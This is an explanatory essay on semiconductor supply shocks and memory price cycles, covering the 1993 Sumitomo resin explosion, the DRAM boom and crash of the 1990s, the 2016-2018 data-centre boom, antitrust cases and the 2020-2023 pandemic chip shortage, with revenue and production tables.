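The best-known price jump of the period had a different cause, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, in western Japan. On 4 July 1993, workers there found gas leaking from a drum of solvent, which had warmed from 40°C to 78°C, probably because other chemicals had leaked into it through a valve. They drained some of the liquid and ran cooling water through the drum, but it exploded, killing one person and injuring three, according to Wakakura and Tamura's *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*.

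The plant made epoxy resin for the plastic packages that protect chips. Tech Monitor put its share of world supply at 60%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column put it at more than half. Later that month, distributors reported that spot prices for memory had risen by at least 30% and in some cases doubled. Five quoted $65 to $72 for the 1 MB module that had cost $33 early the previous week.

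Tech Monitor called this a panic at the time, with good reason. Other resin makers had plenty of spare capacity, and chip makers had resin in their warehouses. The large computer companies also had stocks of chips, so the people paying double were mostly small firms that built a few dozen machines a day. A shortage was still possible, though. In August, Sumitomo was having trouble finding replacement resin, and most companies had only one or two months' supply. An analyst at Baring Securities warned of shortages from November to January, although rival producers in Japan and Taiwan were already increasing output. By 1 December Sumitomo had restarted production, and the American chip makers' association said the industry had avoided a shortage.

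The price of some modules doubled before anyone had lost any chips. Fear of a future shortage was enough to move the small spot market, though the jump might have been smaller if memory had not already been scarce for about a year.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995. Texas Instruments had a joint-venture DRAM plant in the area and expected it to be fully running again by early February. Dataquest found no fundamental loss of supply, yet American spot prices quickly rose by nearly 10% in what its analysts called "an emotional response". The rise began to reverse within two weeks. Memory makers were shipping more than ever during the shortage, although spot prices alone might have suggested that accidents in Japan were causing it.

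Spot prices spiked in July 1993, but the contract prices that most large buyers paid stayed nearly level for three years and then fell sharply. No year of the boom matched 1988, which had the largest annual rise in the price per bit before 2017. People who lived through the period may well remember a price spike, because the explosion made the news and memory took up a growing part of the cost of a PC.

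### From shortage to glut

High margins and a long plateau in prices persuaded makers to invest heavily. According to Patel and colleagues, the chip industry's capital spending at one point exceeded 30% of the value of its production, and companies announced roughly 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996. In 1995, Micron began building a factory of about two million square feet in Lehi, Utah. Japanese and Korean companies opened new fabs and moved quickly to finer processes.

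Forecasters encouraged them. In March 1995 Dataquest expected the shortage to continue through 1996, and in June it predicted no DRAM downturn before the end of the decade. Its director of semiconductor research, Gene Norrett, told a conference in Eindhoven that year that the industry had five more good years ahead and was on a "stairway to heaven", according to the Dutch magazine Computable. He expected chip sales to double to $273 billion by 2000. Several industry executives were less confident. In January 1995 they had told Dataquest privately that the price per bit would start to dip, perhaps as early as that summer, and its analysts wrote that some "have already started to sleep uncomfortably".

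Dataquest had seen that production lines could be converted to the wide 16-megabit chip, but its forecast relied on a weak assumption that the chip would arrive slowly enough to prevent a glut. Once makers could produce the chip in volume, they had a strong reason to convert quickly, because each converted line yielded two or three times as many bits. A company that delayed would still have been making 4-megabit chips while its rivals sold the same amount of memory at a lower price.

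From December 1995 to August 1996, the average price of Micron's 4-megabit chip fell by 78%. If other makers' prices fell as far, the $210 of DRAM in a Pentium PC would have cost less than $50. Micron produced about 95% more megabits in its 1996 financial year than in 1995, but only 17% more wafers. The rest of the increase came from larger wafers, smaller chips, better yields and a shift towards chips that held more data. Micron's shipments rose by 77%, less than its production, so its stock of unsold memory grew.

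The fabs and equipment that makers ordered in 1993 and 1994, along with the converted lines, contributed more to this first fall in prices than the 50 fabs announced in 1995 and 1996. Most of those 50 cannot have caused it, because they would have taken about two years to build. The ones that went ahead added capacity in 1997 and 1998, when the market already had too much. Micron suspended work at Lehi in February 1996, within about two months of the first price falls, but it had spent some $700 million on the building by 1998.

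Customers made the fall steeper by using up the chips they had stored. Report titles in Dataquest's *Semiconductor Supply and Pricing Worldwide 1996* (1996) show that orders and waiting times were falling "further" in its spring survey of chip buyers, while inventories rose. A company that stockpiles chips for fear of a shortage has little reason to do so once chips are easy to get, and no reason to buy early when the price is dropping every week. Chipmakers can therefore lose orders for a few months even though people are using as much memory as before.

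DRAM revenue fell by 40% in 1996, even though PC shipments grew by almost 20%, to 72 million. *DRAM market down*, an item on the website Optics.org, cites Dataquest figures showing that the whole chip market shrank by 7% that year but would have grown by 6% without DRAM. The crash thus began as a glut of one kind of chip while the computer market was still healthy.

The table shows the boom and the crash in world revenue and in the results of one maker, Micron, whose financial years end around the start of September. The figures come from Dataquest, Micron's 1996 filing and its *Form 10-K* (1998).

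| Year | World DRAM revenue | Micron's price per megabit | Micron's net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $14.4 billion | roughly stable | – |
| 1994 | $22.9 billion | roughly stable | $401 million |
| 1995 | $41.8 billion | roughly stable | $844 million |
| 1996 | $25.2 billion | −45% | $594 million |
| 1997 | $25.9 billion (forecast) | −75% | $332 million |
| 1998 | $29.4 billion (forecast) | −60% | −$234 million |

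The 45% fall for 1996 is smaller than the 78% fall in the 4-megabit price because it compares full-year averages, and Micron's 1996 fiscal year began with several months of boom prices. The revenue figures for 1997 and 1998 are Dataquest forecasts from April 1997, and the 1998 forecast was almost certainly much too high. Micron's DRAM sales, calculated from the shares of revenue in its accounts, fell from about $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.7 billion in 1997 and $1.3 billion in 1998.

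After three annual falls, Micron's price per megabit in 1998 was about 5.5% of its 1995 level (0.55 × 0.25 × 0.40). At the long-run rate of decline, the price would have fallen to 10% of its 1993 level by 1998. The crash therefore took prices well below the trend, to roughly half of what they would have been without the boom. The comparison is only approximate because it uses one company's prices.

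The fall paused in the spring of 1997, when Micron's price per megabit rose by 6% from the previous quarter, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis*. But Micron's output was still growing fast, by 48%, 55% and 31% in three successive quarters, which tripled it in nine months. The 16-megabit chip sold for about $12 in the summer of 1996 and $6.50 a year later, and by September 1997 its spot price was below $5.30.

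Micron could triple its output during the glut because its costs were falling almost as fast as the price. Its gross margin on chips was still 44% in the summer of 1997, when many of its competitors were losing money. The price plateau had left a wide gap between price and cost, so prices had to fall for a long time before the most efficient makers had any reason to stop increasing output. For each of them, making more bits per wafer was also the best way to offset the lower price, but prices fell further when they all did it.

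The Asian financial crisis, which began in 1997, made the crash worse. Late that year it hit South Korea, home of some of the largest memory makers. The fall in the Korean currency lowered those companies' costs in dollars when they urgently needed dollars to repay debts, which probably encouraged them to keep exporting. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* says that the price per bit fell by half or more in both 1997 and 1998, and that it had never before done so two years in a row. The titles of quarterly surveys from Dataquest (1998) described spot prices as "at/below cost" by July 1998 and as below cost in November.

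### Sales, mergers and price-fixing

Several large companies left the memory business. Motorola and Texas Instruments, which had been among the world's biggest chip makers, both gave up their memory operations in 1998. Texas Instruments closed its DRAM factory in Richardson, Texas, in June and completed the sale of nearly all its memory business to Micron on 30 September. The sale included a factory in Italy, a packaging plant in Singapore, and stakes in joint ventures in Singapore and Japan.

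The terms show how little demand there was for memory fabs that autumn. Texas Instruments gave Micron the factories and $550 million in cash in return for about 28.9 million Micron shares and $950 million of Micron's debt. Micron still warned its shareholders that the purchase would add to its short-term losses.

On 19 October, less than three weeks later, Intel invested $500 million in Micron for rights to about 6% of its shares. Micron agreed to develop a new type of DRAM that Intel's future processors would use, to meet targets for production and investment, and to make part of its output available to Intel for five years. Intel was securing supply while memory was selling below cost. It presumably feared that memory makers would invest too little during the slump to meet the next rise in demand.

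The Korean and Japanese industries consolidated soon afterwards. Hyundai took over the memory business of LG, formerly Goldstar, in 1999, and the combined company later became Hynix and then SK Hynix. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM operations into a joint venture that took the name Elpida in 2000. Toshiba left the ordinary DRAM market at the end of 2001, when it sold its American DRAM plant to Micron.

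Some of the companies that remained also conspired to fix prices. The US Department of Justice brought criminal cases over sales made between 1999 and June 2002 to large computer makers, including Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Apple. Infineon, a German maker, pleaded guilty in 2004 and paid a $160 million fine. Hynix paid $185 million and Samsung $300 million in 2005, and Elpida paid $84 million in 2006. Micron avoided a fine because it cooperated with the investigation. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine memory makers a total of €331 million for a cartel that it said ran from July 1998 to June 2002. It did not fine Micron, which had reported the cartel.

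These cases do not cover the boom, and the pricing of 1993–1995 doesn't look much like a cartel's. The Japanese makers all kept to about 1,200 yen for a 4-megabit chip, and in early 1995 their Korean and American competitors were waiting to see whether they would raise it, but companies can follow one another's prices without an agreement. The price was also lower than buyers would have paid. The cartel came after three years of ruinous competition, when the makers had a strong motive to limit competition and fewer rivals to bring into an agreement.

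### Why the crash was likely

By the end of 1995, the boom had lasted more than three years, longer than most memory booms, and prices were very likely to fall. Contract prices were three or four times their usual level relative to trend. Costs had kept falling, so a maker could cut its price a long way and still earn a profit on each chip. Every company could see this opportunity, and none could easily reverse its investments once made. Even a nearly correct forecast of PC sales did not protect them. Dataquest had expected 65 million PCs in 1996 and later counted 72 million.

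The speed of the crash had more to do with the circumstances of the time. The wide 16-megabit chip had arrived late, holding back a large amount of capacity that makers then released within about a year. They were also moving to larger wafers, and DRAM density was increasing far faster than it does now. Without these changes, prices would probably still have fallen, but perhaps by 40% or 50% in 1996 instead of by more than three quarters in eight months.

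A memory maker also gains less from holding back output when it has many competitors. When Micron stopped building at Lehi, it gave up future output but did little to support the price, because about twenty competitors could fill the gap. In a market with three dominant makers, each has more to gain from holding back, although, as the price-fixing cases show, such restraint has not always been lawful.

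## The data-centre memory boom of 2016–2018

Twenty years after the 1996 crash, three companies made nearly all the world's DRAM: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Prices rose for about two years from the second half of 2016, largely because cloud companies wanted servers with more memory. Patel and colleagues say people often cite this boom as a good analogue for the AI one. The boom also helps test the popular argument, made about the present shortage, that an industry with so few makers no longer has to go through a bust.

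### More memory in servers and phones

Cloud providers use virtualisation software to divide one physical server among many customers. Each customer's programs need their own share of DRAM, so fitting more customers on a machine requires more memory. Memory makers welcomed this demand because they earned more on server memory than on memory for PCs or phones. Data centres were also moving to Purley, a new generation of Intel server hardware, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Contract Prices to Fall by Over 20% QoQ in 1Q19* (2019). Such an upgrade brings a burst of orders that stops once the new machines are in place.

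Phones needed more memory too. I-Connect007's *4Q DRAM Sales Put Exclamation Point On An Amazing Year of Growth* describes people in less developed countries replacing basic phones, which had almost no DRAM, with their first smartphones, which had a gigabyte. The three makers' combined revenue from DRAM and flash reached a record $37.3 billion in the third quarter of 2018. Kuan, in *Top-3 memory chipmakers combined revenues hit record high in 3Q18*, attributes this mostly to servers and phones that each contained more memory.

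### A slowdown in supply

Slow supply growth probably contributed about as much to the boom as data centres did. In 2016 the industry shipped 40% more bits than the year before but its revenue fell 8%, according to IC Insights, so the price per bit must have fallen by about a third. In 2017 shipments grew by only 20%, the price per bit rose by 47%, and the market grew by 77%.

IC Insights expected demand for bits to grow by 30% in 2017. The industry had increased supply by 40% in 2016, so there might have been no shortage if makers had kept up that pace. The comparison makes 2016 look slightly better than it was, since very low prices that year must have led some buyers to take more memory than they otherwise would have.

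Memory makers were converting their DRAM lines to process nodes of 20 nanometres and below, which reduced output during the conversion. They were also putting a lot of money and factory space into 3D NAND, a new form of flash memory that stacks its cells in layers, and this left less space for DRAM. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, expected 3D NAND to add more capacity than any other kind of chip in 2018 and 2019, with growth of 41% and then 27%. The slump of 2016 probably also discouraged companies from building DRAM fabs.

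In July 2017, IC Insights' *2H17 DRAM, NAND ASP Growth to Cool, But Yearly Growth Strong* (2017) forecast that the number of DRAM chips sold would fall that year. The number of bits still rose because each chip held more of them, so counting chips would make the slowdown look like a cut.

If demand grew by 30% and supply by 20%, the gap was about 8% of supply. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier, 0.1 for supply and 0.3 for demand, that gap should have raised the price by about 20%. The price actually rose by 47%, which implies that the elasticities added up to less than 0.2, or that buyers were ordering more than they needed.

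IC Insights found a correlation of −0.88 between the monthly price per bit and the annual growth in bits shipped from January 2017 to January 2018, and concluded that high prices were holding back demand. But slower growth in supply would also push prices up and produce the same correlation, so the figure is little evidence of how buyers behaved. Rumours that phone makers were planning future models with 4 gigabytes of memory instead of 5 were weak direct evidence that buyers were responding to price.

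### The peak and the fall

DRAM prices flattened in the third quarter of 2018. Makers still raised their DRAM revenue because they shipped more bits, in Samsung's case from new production lines, according to *Global DRAM Revenue to Reach a New Record in 3Q18* (2018) by DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price tracking division. DRAMeXchange put Samsung's operating margin on DRAM at 70%, up from 62% a year earlier, so the company kept 70 cents of every dollar of DRAM sales after running costs.

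The table shows the three makers' combined DRAM revenue and their operating margins on DRAM. It draws on DRAMeXchange's quarterly surveys, including *2Q19 DRAM Revenue Falls by 9.1% QoQ* (2019) and a later one reproduced in CDRinfo's *Global DRAM Revenue Holds Steady in 4Q19* (2020). The revenue figures for the first and third quarters of 2019 are calculated from the growth rates in those surveys. Micron's financial quarters end about a month before the others'.

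| Quarter | Combined revenue | Samsung's margin | SK Hynix's margin | Micron's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | $26.8 billion | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Q1 2019 | $15.6 billion | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Q2 2019 | $14.1 billion | 41% | 28% | 35% |
| Q3 2019 | $14.9 billion | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| Q4 2019 | $14.8 billion | 36% | 19% | 20% |

Revenue fell by 47% in three quarters. The contract price of an 8-gigabyte PC memory module fell further, from $68 in the third quarter of 2018 to $25.50 in July 2019, a drop of more than 62%. The fall in spot prices from early 2018 was ample warning, since most contract prices did not start falling until October.

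New output arrived just as the largest customers needed to buy less memory. In January 2019 TrendForce reported that the big North American data-centre operators held at least five to six weeks' worth of server memory, apparently double their normal stock or more. Suppose one of them uses the same amount of memory every week and cuts its stock from six weeks' worth to three over a 13-week quarter. It buys only ten weeks' worth, so its orders fall by 23% even though its use hasn't changed. While it was building up that stock, it had been buying more than it used, and memory makers could easily have mistaken those orders for lasting growth.

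Demand also weakened for other reasons. Demand from the Purley upgrade was fading, the trade dispute between the United States and China was making companies cautious, and cryptocurrency miners were buying fewer graphics cards, which carry their own DRAM. Customers were also waiting for lower prices, as they had in 1996. Most contracts changed from quarterly to monthly, so price cuts reached buyers sooner. Contract prices for PC memory fell by nearly 30% in the first quarter of 2019, the sharpest quarterly fall since 2011, according to DRAMeXchange's *First Quarter DRAM Contract Prices See a Rare, Large Down-Correction* (2019). Server memory prices fell by almost 35% in the second quarter. Phone memory prices, which had risen the least during the boom, fell the least.

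In July 2019 a dispute between Japan and South Korea over exports of chipmaking materials raised fears for Korean chip production, and spot prices jumped. The Sumitomo explosion had caused a similar scare in 1993, when memory was already scarce. In 2019 memory makers had large stocks and had lost little production, and contract prices kept falling.

In April 2017, Gartner (2017) predicted the fall, saying that new DRAM and flash capacity would bring a correction in 2019. This was a much better forecast than Dataquest's in 1995. Electronic Design's *DRAM Growth Tops Industry Ranking in 2018, Outlook Dims for 2019* reports a less accurate forecast from IC Insights, made much closer to the downturn, that DRAM sales would slip by just 1% in 2019.

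### Accusations of price-fixing

Buyers complained during the boom, knowing that memory makers had run a cartel around 2000. In April 2018 a class action in California accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of conspiring to hold back supply. The complaint put their combined share of the world's DRAM in 2017 at about 96%, according to Caixin Global's *Chipmakers Micron, Hynix Confirm Probe by Chinese Regulator* (2018).

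China opened an inquiry the following month, the first major antitrust case for a regulator it had set up in March. Micron told investors that officials had made unannounced visits to its sales offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen on 31 May. In November, Chinese officials said they had found "massive evidence" of anti-competitive behaviour but gave no examples. Silicon UK's *China Finds ‘Massive Evidence’ Of DRAM Price-Fixing* notes that some observers saw the inquiry as possible leverage in the trade dispute. Micron still listed the inquiry as open in late 2023, along with six Canadian cases, but its report for the quarter to 27 November 2025 lists none of them, so the Chinese inquiry seems to have lapsed or ended quietly.

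The American cases failed. A federal judge dismissed the claims of indirect purchasers, people who had bought products containing DRAM, in September 2019, and they filed an amended complaint the next month, according to Simpson Thacher (2022), the law firm that defended Micron. That complaint was also dismissed, and the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal on 7 March 2022. The court found that the complaint did not plausibly suggest an agreement to fix prices, and in May it declined to rehear the case, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) from O'Melveny, the law firm that represented Samsung. Companies that had bought DRAM directly from the makers then dropped their appeal, according to O'Melveny's *Making History*.

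American law forbids competitors to agree on output, but it allows a company to limit its output because it expects the others to do the same. In a market with three makers, the two can look almost identical from outside. Early in 2018 all three publicly forecast that their bit shipments would grow by about 20% that year. Those forecasts could have come from a cartel or from three companies struggling with the same difficult process nodes. The court dismissed the complaint before trial, so its ruling did not settle whether the makers had coordinated.

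Buyers sued the same companies again in June 2026, accusing them of fixing supply and prices in the current shortage, according to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*. In November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss a proposed class action, which the makers had called "a rerun" of the 2018 case. The judge found that the plaintiffs had some new evidence of collusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. The case can now proceed, but the judge has not ruled that the companies broke the law.

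### Whether three makers softened the fall

The 2019 glut is strong evidence that concentration alone does not end the memory cycle. With only three makers, each had more to gain from holding back output than makers had in the 1990s. They planned to limit new capacity in 2019 and slowed their move to newer process nodes, but they had already built up large stocks and wanted to sell them. In the second quarter, Samsung shipped about 15% more bits than in the first and SK Hynix about 13% more, while prices fell by more than 20%.

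In its first year, the fall was only slightly milder than the crash of the 1990s, which weakens the argument that industry concentration made it much milder. World DRAM revenue fell by 40% in 1996. In 2019 Samsung's memory revenue fell by 34%, according to Gartner (2020), and Gartner's final figures show total revenue down by 38.5% at SK Hynix and 31.9% at Micron. These figures include flash, whose sales fell less than DRAM's, so the fall in DRAM revenue alone was probably close to that of 1996. Prices fell somewhat less, by 62% over about ten months, compared with 78% in eight months for Micron's main chip in 1996.

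The reply is much stronger for the years that followed. In the 1990s prices fell for three years and ended at roughly half the level implied by the long-run trend. After 2018 the worst of the slump was over in little more than a year. By the end of 2019 most computer and phone makers had cut their inventories to fairly normal levels, and contract prices for PC and server memory rose in the first quarter of 2020.

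Prices also stayed closer to their trend. If DRAM prices rose by about 90% in the boom, as Bajarin says, and then fell by 62%, they were roughly 30% lower in mid-2019 than before the boom. AI Impacts finds that memory prices have fallen by about 15% a year since 2010, a rate that would cut them tenfold in about 14 years. At that rate, prices would have fallen by nearly 40% in three years, so mid-2019 prices were still slightly above the trend. This comparison combines a price for all DRAM with one for PC modules, and it starts from the slump of 2016. Starting from 2015 would make 2019 look worse, but nowhere near as bad as 1998.

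All three makers also stayed profitable on DRAM throughout 2019. That is less impressive given that Micron made a profit in 1996 and 1997 too, and reported a loss only in the third year of the 1990s crash.

Flash memory is a rough comparison for DRAM because it had more suppliers and went through the same slump. *Mixed memories* (2020), citing figures from the research firm Yole, reports that flash makers as a group still had an operating margin of −3% at the end of 2019, and that only Samsung made a profit on flash. In the same quarter, the least profitable of the three big DRAM makers had a margin of 19%. But flash makers had also been adding capacity very quickly, so the number of suppliers can't explain the whole difference.

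Slower technical progress probably also helped DRAM makers. Converting a production line added far fewer bits in 2019 than in 1996, so even a market with twenty makers would have had less new memory to absorb.

The next slump was harsher, though the same three companies still dominated DRAM. Micron reported an operating loss of $1.1 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion for the quarter to 30 November 2023. Those figures include its flash business, but they give buyers and investors less reason to expect the fairly comfortable margins of 2019 from a market with three makers.

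## The pandemic chip shortage of 2020–2023

The memory slump of 2022–2023 came at the end of a much broader chip shortage. From late 2020, carmakers stopped production lines because they could not get enough of the cheap chips that control engines, brakes and windows. Makers of medical devices, games consoles and broadband equipment also ran short. Chip makers were selling far more chips than before the pandemic, but the virus also closed factories and ships queued outside ports, and many people remember the shortage as a logistics crisis.

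*Understanding the global chip shortages* (Kleinhans and Hess, 2021) argues that several shortages occurred at once, in different parts of the industry and for different reasons. Some of the causes predated the pandemic, and the best-known accidents happened only after carmakers had started to run short of chips.

### Cancelled orders and full fabs

In March 2020 carmakers closed their plants, expected weak sales and cancelled orders for chips. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying laptops, tablets and games consoles, so chip makers gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. *Understanding Systemic Disruption from the Covid-19-induced Semiconductor Shortage for the Auto Industry* (Ramani, Ghosh and Sodhi, 2022) reconstructs this sequence from 209 news articles. When car buyers returned later that year, carmakers placed larger orders, but the chip makers' fabs were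 already nearly full.

The carmakers' mistake lasted only a few months. US car production fell sharply from March to June 2020, was back at its 2019 level from July to October, and dropped again from November, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022). The delay before the second drop fits the time it takes to make a chip. Processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks, sometimes 20, and packaging and testing can bring the total to more than six months. A carmaker that renewed its orders in July could expect few chips before the winter, even from a supplier with spare capacity.

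But the cancellations cannot explain why the fabs were full. Carmakers bought only about 8.6% of the world's chips by value in 2021. Cancelling half their orders for four months would have freed less than 1.5% of a year's output. Carmakers suffered more than laptop makers because they lost their place in the queue, but some buyers would have gone short even without the cancellations. The Chicago Fed calls the story of the cancelled orders accurate but "incomplete".

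Kleinhans and Hess put demand first among the causes of the shortage. Fabs were using 95% of their capacity on average by the third quarter of 2020, before the accidents of 2021. In the spring of 2021, the chief executive of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, said its fabs had run at over 100% of capacity for a year. Some of this demand was unrelated to the pandemic. After the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, other Chinese firms began hoarding chips in case they faced restrictions too.

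World sales revenue from chips was 18%, 29% and 28% higher in the first three quarters of 2021 than a year earlier, an average of 25%. Forecasters expected the number of chips sold that year to rise by 21%, so revenue per chip was probably up by only about 3%. In September 2021 world trade in chips was 19% above its long-term trend, according to the IMF working paper *Supply Bottlenecks* (2022), and Taiwan's exports were 27% above theirs.

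Judged by prices and quantities, the shortage came from a rise in demand. In the Bank for International Settlements' *Online annex for Bulletin on "Global supply chain disruptions"*, Igan, Rungcharoenkitkul and Takahashi describe the chip shortages as more a mismatch than "an aggregate phenomenon", with fast-growing buyers such as PC makers crowding out others such as carmakers.

### Too few fabs for older chips

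Cars mostly use chips from mature nodes, the older and cheaper generations of manufacturing technology. The consultancy Roland Berger estimated that an average petrol or diesel car contains more than 1,000 chips, 95% of them from mature nodes. Carmakers prefer these chips because they have a long record of surviving heat, cold and vibration, and because a car model stays in production for seven to nine years and needs spare parts for another ten.

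Analysts cited by the Chicago Fed put the growth of mature capacity at 2% a year, compared with over 10% for the whole chip industry. A new fab can cost $10 billion or more, which is hard to earn back from chips that sell for very little. Makers that still wanted to expand could have trouble finding equipment for older processes, which was already scarce before 2020.

Meanwhile, the average number of chips in a vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, a growth rate of about 19% a year. Capacity growing at 2% could not have kept up with that for long. But cars share these fabs with many other products, and the fabs had some spare capacity before the pandemic, so the gap between the two growth rates exaggerates how quickly a shortage was approaching. It seems likely that carmakers would have run short of chips in the early 2020s even without the pandemic, though probably less suddenly.

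### The Commerce Department survey

The best evidence on the causes comes from chip buyers and makers. In September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked them about demand, stocks and bottlenecks, and it received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip maker. It summarized the responses in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022).

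Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. That is about 8% a year, which is not unusual for the chip industry. But if mature capacity grew by 2% a year, it was only 4% larger after two years, which leaves a gap of about 12% before counting the effects of fires or lockdowns. Fabs could close part of this gap by using more of their existing capacity. The department cites Semiconductor Industry Association figures showing that fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021.

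Buyers also used up their stocks. For the chips that were hardest to get, the median stock fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. This gave buyers a one-time extra supply of about a month. After that, a closure of two or three weeks at a plant in Asia could stop a factory in the United States.

Respondents named fab capacity as the main bottleneck, followed by materials and the plants that package and test chips. The department did not list shipping among the main bottlenecks.

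The 17% probably overstates the growth in demand for chips in general, because buyers highlighted the chips they had trouble buying, and it may include duplicate orders. The department wanted Congress to fund new American fabs and used the results to argue for this. Its finding about capacity suited that argument, but Kleinhans and Hess had already reached a similar conclusion about how full the fabs were.

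### The Texas storm and the Renesas fire

In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to chip fabs in Austin, Texas. Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers, worth $286–357 million, and the Dutch car-chip maker NXP lost about $100 million, according to figures collected in *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023). A short power cut can do a lot of damage because wafers spend months in a fab. Kleinhans and Hess note that a fab could in principle lose 12 weeks of production from one outage.

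On 19 March 2021, a fire broke out at a Renesas plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas had 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers, small chips that each run one function of a vehicle, according to the news report *Global auto recovery to take more hits from Japan chip plant fire*. The company expected to need at least 100 days to get back to normal. It restarted the line on 17 April and regained its previous production level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

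The fire cost Renesas about $171 million. Adding the losses at Samsung and NXP gives at most $630 million, less than 0.15% of a world chip market of about $450 billion. The loss was a far larger share of the supply of car microcontrollers. If the fire had stopped all of Renesas's output for 97 days, the world would have lost about 8% of a year's supply. The true figure must be lower, because Renesas had other lines and this one restarted in April. But carmakers had almost no stock to cover a loss of even a few per cent.

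### Closures in Southeast Asia

Wafers must be cut into chips, packaged and tested before carmakers can use them. Much of this work takes place in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. It needs more workers than making the wafers, so lockdowns disrupt it more. Fulthorpe and Amsrud, analysts at the research firm IHS Markit, wrote in August 2021 that wafers had been the main constraint in the first half of the year, and that packaging and testing were becoming a constraint. The wafer shortage had mainly affected microcontrollers, but packaging problems could delay every kind of chip in a car, including sensors and power supplies.

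Malaysia handled 13% of the world's car chips, and a lockdown that began in June created a backlog of two and a half months, according to IHS Markit's estimates in Euronews (2021). Ford closed a pickup truck plant near Kansas City for a week and blamed the pandemic in Malaysia. Toyota had stockpiled chips and avoided the worst of the shortage until then, but it also cut its September production because of infections and lockdowns in Southeast Asia, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported.

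In August, Fulthorpe and Amsrud expected the chip shortage to reduce global vehicle production by 1.8–2.1 million in the third quarter, not counting Toyota's latest cuts. The eventual estimate was 3.5 million, about 1.5 million more than forecast, probably mostly because the closures in Southeast Asia were worse than expected.

### Freight delays

In the spring of 2020, empty containers piled up in Western ports, and when trade recovered, there were too few of them in Asia. *Sources of supply chain disruptions and their impact on euro area manufacturing* (De Santis, 2021) reports that container ships spent 11% longer in port in the first half of 2021 than in 2018–2019, with increases of 25% in France and 42% in Germany. A ship also blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021.

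This matters much less for chips than for furniture, because chips are light and valuable, so companies usually send them by air. Air freight also became more expensive, but higher rates or a few days' delay can't explain why the average wait for a chip rose by more than ten weeks. Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul (2021), in *Bottlenecks*, show that container volumes at ports in both the United States and China were above their 2019 level, so much of the congestion came from people buying more goods.

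Freight problems may have done more harm indirectly. Late deliveries of machinery slowed the expansion of fabs, and carmakers had to wait for bulky parts that do travel by sea. But freight was the weakest of the main causes, so "logistics-driven" is a poor description of the chip shortage.

### How much each cause mattered

De Santis, an economist at the European Central Bank, used a statistical model to estimate the causes of the delays that euro area manufacturers suffered between October 2020 and September 2021. About 45% came from demand, 45% from supply bottlenecks and 10% from other cost increases. The model covers all manufactured goods, so the figures for chips could be quite different.

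The number of vehicles carmakers failed to build gives a rough estimate for cars alone. In the table, the figures for the first two quarters of 2021 come from Fulthorpe and Amsrud, and most of the others come from S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). The fourth-quarter figure is S&P's total for the year, more than 9.5 million, minus the first three quarters.

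| Period | Vehicles not built for lack of chips | Disruptions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2021 | 1.44 million | Texas storm |
| Q2 2021 | 2.60 million | Renesas fire |
| Q3 2021 | 3.5 million | Closures in Southeast Asia |
| Q4 2021 | about 2.0 million | Backlog from the closures |
| 2022 | 3.0 million | Lockdowns in China, war in Ukraine |
| First half of 2023 | 0.52 million | – |

Before accounting for the fire and the Texas weather, IHS Markit had expected about 1 million vehicles to be lost in the first quarter of 2021. That is a fair measure of the losses from the surge in demand, the lost place in the queue and the lack of mature capacity, excluding accidents. If those losses had continued at 1 million vehicles a quarter, they would account for about 4 million of the year's 9.5 million, or 42%. The storm, the fire, the closures and everything else would account for the other 58%.

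This split is close to De Santis's, but that may be a coincidence. The underlying shortage probably got worse during 2021 as buyers ran out of stock. If so, 58% is too high. The causes also made each other worse. With 40 days of chips in stock, as in 2019, a carmaker could have kept producing through a closure of two or three weeks in Malaysia, and a fab with spare capacity could have made up some of the output that Renesas lost.

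So the main cause of the shortage depends on the market, as it does with memory. Across all chips, it was clearly demand. For carmakers, lost production may have mattered as much or more in 2021, though mainly because demand had already used up the industry's reserves.

### How small changes in demand grow

In the 1990s the maker of Pampers found that babies used nappies at a steady rate, but that orders fluctuated more the further up the supply chain they were placed. The World Economic Forum (2021) used this example to explain the "bullwhip effect", in which small changes in customer demand become large changes in orders at the other end of the supply chain.

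Suppose every firm in a supply chain sells 100 units a month and wants to keep two months of sales in stock, which is 200 units. Sales to the public then rise to 110. The first firm has 90 units left and wants 220, so it orders 130. Its supplier sells those 130, has 70 left, wants 260 and orders 190. The next supplier sells those 190, has 10 left, wants 380 and orders 370.

Each step in the chain triples the increase, from 10% to 30%, 90% and 270%. A third of each increase replaces the extra goods the firm has just sold, and the rest raises its stock to match the higher sales. A chip maker at the end of this chain would receive orders for 270% more chips because the public had bought 10% more goods.

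The second month may be worse for the chip maker. If the public keeps buying 110 and all the orders have arrived, the first firm has the stock it wants and orders 110. Its supplier now expects to sell 110 a month and has too much stock, so it orders only 70, and the next supplier orders nothing.

| | Before | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to the public | 100 | 110 | 110 |
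| First firm's order | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Its supplier's order | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| The next supplier's order | 100 | 370 | 0 |

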